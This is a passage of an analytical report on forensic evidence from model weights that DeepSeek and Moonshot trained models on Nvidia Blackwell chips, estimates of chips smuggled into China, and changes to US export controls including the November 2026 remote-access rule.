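√(2 × ln(6 × 10^12)) ≈ √58.8 ≈ 7.7 sigma

Unemployment Labs rounds this to 8. For each of the six Blackwell models, DePue's strongest evidence is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and every individual test he reports is at least 20 sigma. Chance does not plausibly explain results this large.

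A mistake in the method could still produce a strong match to the wrong chip, so DePue also tested it on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. This is good evidence, but 24 cases are too few to show that the method is almost never wrong, because one with a 12 per cent error rate would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty. The result for Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra is 152 cores, which fits Nvidia's statement that it used the GB200 for one phase of that model's training. The results for all four companies also go from Hopper to Blackwell as their models get newer, a pattern that a random fault in the method would be unlikely to produce.

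DePue found a more serious problem, which was a different chip that divides the work in the same way. AMD's MI300X can run with 148 or 152 of its processing units switched on, and he confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. He told the two makes apart by small differences in how they carry out one calculation. Owen reports that AMD and Nvidia hardware would give different results for 377 values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia in 363 of them and AMD in none.

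This test could not rule out AMD chips for the other five models, including V4-Pro. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Using AMD's MI300X would also do little to clear the companies, since the United States restricts its export to China as well.

DePue has published his code and samples of the weights so that others can repeat some of the experiments. As of 16 November, according to Antipov, there was no independent confirmation of all the findings. Replication matters more than usual because DePue used to work for an American competitor of the companies he studied. The public files make it fairly easy, and anyone with a B300 can test the V4-Flash result.

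### How many chips?

DePue also estimated the size of each training run. He calculated the number of operations with the same rule of thumb that gives V3's total, divided it by a chip's speed at 35 per cent of its peak, and assumed that most of the runs lasted two to three months.

V3's figures are public, so they can serve as a check. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak, an H800 performs about 346 trillion operations a second, so the training would take about 2.6 million GPU-hours, or 2,000 to 2,250 chips running for seven to eight weeks. DePue estimates 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the model, and DeepSeek reported 2,048.

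For V4-Pro he arrives at 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. Working backwards shows how much computation this implies. The 16-bit peak of a GB200 is about 2,500 trillion operations a second, and 35 per cent of that is 875 trillion. For 2,250 chips, the total is:

- in two months, about 1.0 × 10^25 operations
- in three months, about 1.5 × 10^25 operations

This is roughly three to five times as much as V3 needed, which is believable for a much larger model released 16 months later. But DeepSeek has not said how long the run took or how efficiently it used its chips. DePue's full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips, and he says he is not confident in these numbers. Antipov gives higher numbers, about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3, possibly from an earlier version of the estimates. The published table has 2,000 to 3,000 for K3.

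V4-Flash would have needed another 1,000 to 1,500 chips. If DeepSeek trained the two models at the same time on separate clusters, it used about 3,000 to 4,000 in all, which is consistent with The Information's figure of "several thousand". The ranges are so wide, though, that this agreement is only weak evidence.

The types of chip match The Information's account less closely. Its sources described eight-chip servers, which is how server makers commonly sell B200s and B300s, and V4-Flash matches those chips. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72 that are much harder to take apart and get past customs. If that match is right, DeepSeek may have had another source of chips for its larger model, perhaps a data centre abroad.

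### What the weights can't show

DePue's method identifies the chip that created a model's starting weights. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that this supports, "without proving", the conclusion that Blackwell chips also did the training, although in its list of findings it describes the six models as reading as "Blackwell-trained". Initialisation takes very little computing, so a company could do it on a few Blackwell chips and train the model on other chips. But it would have little reason to, because engineers normally initialise a model on the cluster that will train it. Blackwell chips therefore probably did train most of the six models.

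The method also cannot settle the older argument about H100s, because the H100, H200 and H800 all have 132 cores and leave the same pattern. V3's weights are consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but they would look the same if it had used smuggled H100s.

The official's prediction in February was only partly correct. If DeepSeek did try to remove signs of American hardware from V4, it missed the ones in the unused rows. It could easily have overwritten those rows, so it probably did not know that they revealed anything about the hardware. The official's main claim, that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, now has technical support, but the claim about Inner Mongolia does not, because a chip produces the same starting weights wherever it is.

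According to China Money Network, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) described two allegations by the US government, that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and that it had rented time on foreign clouds. Kimi K3's weights support the claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but they would be the same whether it owned the chips or rented them. The location matters because, if Moonshot only used the chips remotely in Thailand, that may well have been legal.

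Renting enough chips is possible. DePue estimated the price of a Blackwell chip from a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 of them were going into Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At that price, about $70,000 each, the chips for the five training runs would cost more than half a billion dollars. By DePue's best estimate, even the largest run would have needed less than a tenth as many chips as ByteDance was getting. DeepSeek could have trained V4 in a data centre like that without bringing any chips into China. The evidence that it smuggled them still comes from The Information's unnamed sources and an anonymous official.

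## What the case showed about how well the controls work

According to CSIS, many commentators in the United States and China took the success of DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the export controls had failed. But controls can fall short in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The rules may allow the sale of a chip that is too powerful, smugglers may bring in chips that the rules forbid, or a Chinese company may use chips in another country without breaking any rule.

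If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it says, the model is the clearest example of a rule that allowed too much. CSIS attributes much of the company's success to the "lagging impact" of the flawed 2022 controls, since the chips kept working long after sales stopped. Those sales were legal, so stricter enforcement would not have stopped them.

The evidence that DeepSeek used smuggled chips comes mostly from anonymous sources. The evidence about Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 also carries traces of Blackwell hardware, is more specific. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that, according to Chinese financing filings, a subsidiary of a business that sells alcohol online supplied banned Nvidia servers to a firm that distributes drones, and that firm leases them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, someone,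 though not necessarily Moonshot, broke US rules to get the servers into China.

The only direct claim about DeepSeek legally using chips abroad is the State Department official's remark in 2025 that it was trying to use chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Other Chinese companies did use chips there. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, installed Nvidia servers in the region and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald explains that such arrangements were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed came close to failing this condition. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

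### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that the chips smuggled through the end of 2025 had as much computing capacity as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on diversion from the legal supply chain and the other on resale in China. For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000. For resale, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which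 gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but both are very uncertain. The diversion estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. That range alone could change the total eightfold. The resale estimate borrows part of its method from an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, so their rough agreement is not an independent check.

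Two cases also account for almost 90% of the allegedly smuggled chips. The larger concerns Super Micro, one of the American server makers that the Singapore prosecutors named as victims of fraud. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that Super Micro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, but allege that most of the front company's servers went there. Grunewald, citing reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON, adds that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

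The evidence is weaker in the other large case, Megaspeed. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it audited the company late that year. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents in its list of allegations, though its model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without this case, the alleged total falls to about 170,000.

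Epoch AI's list also includes about 10,000 H100s for Aperia, the company in the Singapore prosecution. SemiAnalysis gave the same number for DeepSeek's H100s, but no public evidence connects the two.

Trade statistics provide evidence independent of prosecutors and journalists. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a later Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if the recorded values include a smuggler's mark-up. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and found that restricted chips were also likely reaching China through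 purchases by universities.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. A Hopper chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell roughly 2, including a share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million Hoppers, or 750,000 Blackwells with the computing capacity of some 1.9 million H100s. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of another year.

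The firm's public argument starts with trade records, in which China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers that travel through Malaysia also add to this gap, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The prices are better evidence. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that they contain AI chips, and Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of these servers may have contained H200s, which the United States began to allow into China in December 2025. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived, and even at $40,000 each they would account for just $1.6 billion. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also rests on private data that outsiders can't check.

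Nvidia denied for years that there was a problem. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

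In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. He didn't estimate the quantity smuggled, so the statement doesn't help to choose between the figures above. But his admission makes Nvidia's earlier denials less persuasive, including its reply that the alleged smuggling of Blackwells to DeepSeek seemed "far-fetched".

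### One training run and a whole country

These totals are enormous compared with what a single model needs. At the top of DePue's best estimate, V4-Pro took 2,500 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so:

2,500 × 2.5 ≈ 6,000 H100-equivalents

6,000 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 1 per cent

Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the share is only about 2 per cent. If enforcement had stopped 99 of every 100 smuggled chips, the rest would have been enough for V4-Pro, provided they all went to DeepSeek. Export controls therefore can't reliably stop a determined company from completing one training run, and V4's existence is weak evidence of how many chips the controls kept out of China.

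Enforcement could still make a difference to China as a whole. The country has many AI companies, and they need chips for experiments and serving users as well as for training. By Epoch AI's median estimate, halving the smuggling would have deprived China of the equivalent of 330,000 H100s, enough for more than fifty training runs the size of V4-Pro's at once.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips amounts to roughly a third of China's computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding chips abroad. That was a little under a tenth of the world total, even with the smuggled chips included. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the capacity available to China.

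### Are the controls futile?

V3 is poor evidence that strict controls fail, because DeepSeek bought the chips for it when the controls were lax. V4 is better evidence for critics of the controls, since DeepSeek probably trained it on Blackwells despite the ban. But even if DeepSeek obtained a few thousand chips, the controls may still have kept it from getting as many as it wanted.

A second criticism is that shortages taught Chinese companies to be efficient. DeepSeek did design much of V3's training around the H800's slow links. But a company with more chips can use the same methods, and CSIS noted that American firms were already adapting DeepSeek's published techniques. It also cited an Epoch AI estimate that AI performance was growing threefold a year from better algorithms and 4.6-fold from more computing power. On those figures, a company that used the best algorithms but added no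 computing power would improve its AI threefold in a year, while one that also added computing power would improve it almost fourteenfold. The calculation is crude, but it shows why efficiency doesn't make up for a lack of chips.

By keeping Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, the controls give them more reason to buy from Huawei, and their money and engineering work help Huawei improve. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips and plans a large data centre that would use them. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried about American controls than before, according to CSIS. CSIS concluded that the controls could work only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and also kept Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. Even then, it thought the controls could at best slow China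 down.

Huawei might have gained many of these customers anyway. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip. And V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek still used Nvidia's chips for training when it could get them.

There is also good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs. Liang complained about the chip bans in 2024 and his engineers did later, though a Chinese company might exaggerate to get the rules relaxed. Prices are more convincing evidence, because buyers would not pay as much as they did if they could easily get chips another way. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. By contrast, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling during the year when H800 sales were legal.

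### What Washington changed

The US government has changed the rules several times since DeepSeek released R1, and not always to tighten them.

| Change | What it covers | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence for the H20 | Sales of a chip that Nvidia made for China | A strong chip on legal sale |
| January 2026: case-by-case review | Licensed sales to China of some stronger chips, including the H200 | Possibly smuggling, by offering a legal alternative |
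| May 2026: guidance on subsidiaries | Sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Legal, or apparently legal, use abroad |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Large data centres that serve Chinese companies, and sales to five countries | Legal use abroad, and smuggling |

Blocking legal chip sales can increase smuggling. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The new licence requirement cut off that supply, and buyers turned to smugglers. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July.

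The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chip, that making more for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent American laboratory must also test the chip.

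The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, so the US government knowingly allowed a chip at least as powerful as the H800 it had banned in 2023. The roughly 40,000 H200s that have arrived in China equal only about 6 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, which is too few to replace the illegal trade.

The May 2026 guidance addressed confusion that the government had created. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

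BIS said a year later that the rules had always applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. By then, officials feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers through such subsidiaries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, described these purchases as legal, whereas BIS's position implies that they broke the rules. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so it may well have trained the model while the scope of the rules was in doubt. If it bought Blackwells through a foreign subsidiary, whether the purchase was legal would depend on whether BIS's interpretation is correct.

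### The rule on remote access

The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Exporters now also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

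The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure from the 2022 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newest Blackwells. DeepSeek's reported training runs show what that means:

- V3's 2,048 H800s would exceed it almost three times over.
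- V4-Pro's estimated 2,500 Blackwells would exceed it about eight times over.
- The 512 H800s that turned V3's base model into R1 would come to about two-thirds of it.

A Chinese company therefore can't easily train a large new model abroad without triggering a licence requirement for the data centre's supplier, but it could still do R1's reinforcement learning. Splitting a large run between several sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Small, unlinked clusters for experiments might stay below it.

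Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable" assertions about whether earlier remote access was legal, so the status of past arrangements may not be settled. The rule covers only overseas data centres, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

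The Commerce Department seems to have been a reluctant regulator. The announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the remote-access rule. Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026) reports that other senior officials had accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick of being too lenient about illicit chip sales. Lutnick replied that tighter restrictions could escalate the trade war with China.

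Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, soon after the policy changed, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. If Chinese companies lose much of the capacity they rent in these data centres, demand for smuggled chips may grow, as it did in April 2025. The new licences for Southeast Asia should make the known smuggling routes harder to use, but Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of chips reaching China is re-export from the United States.
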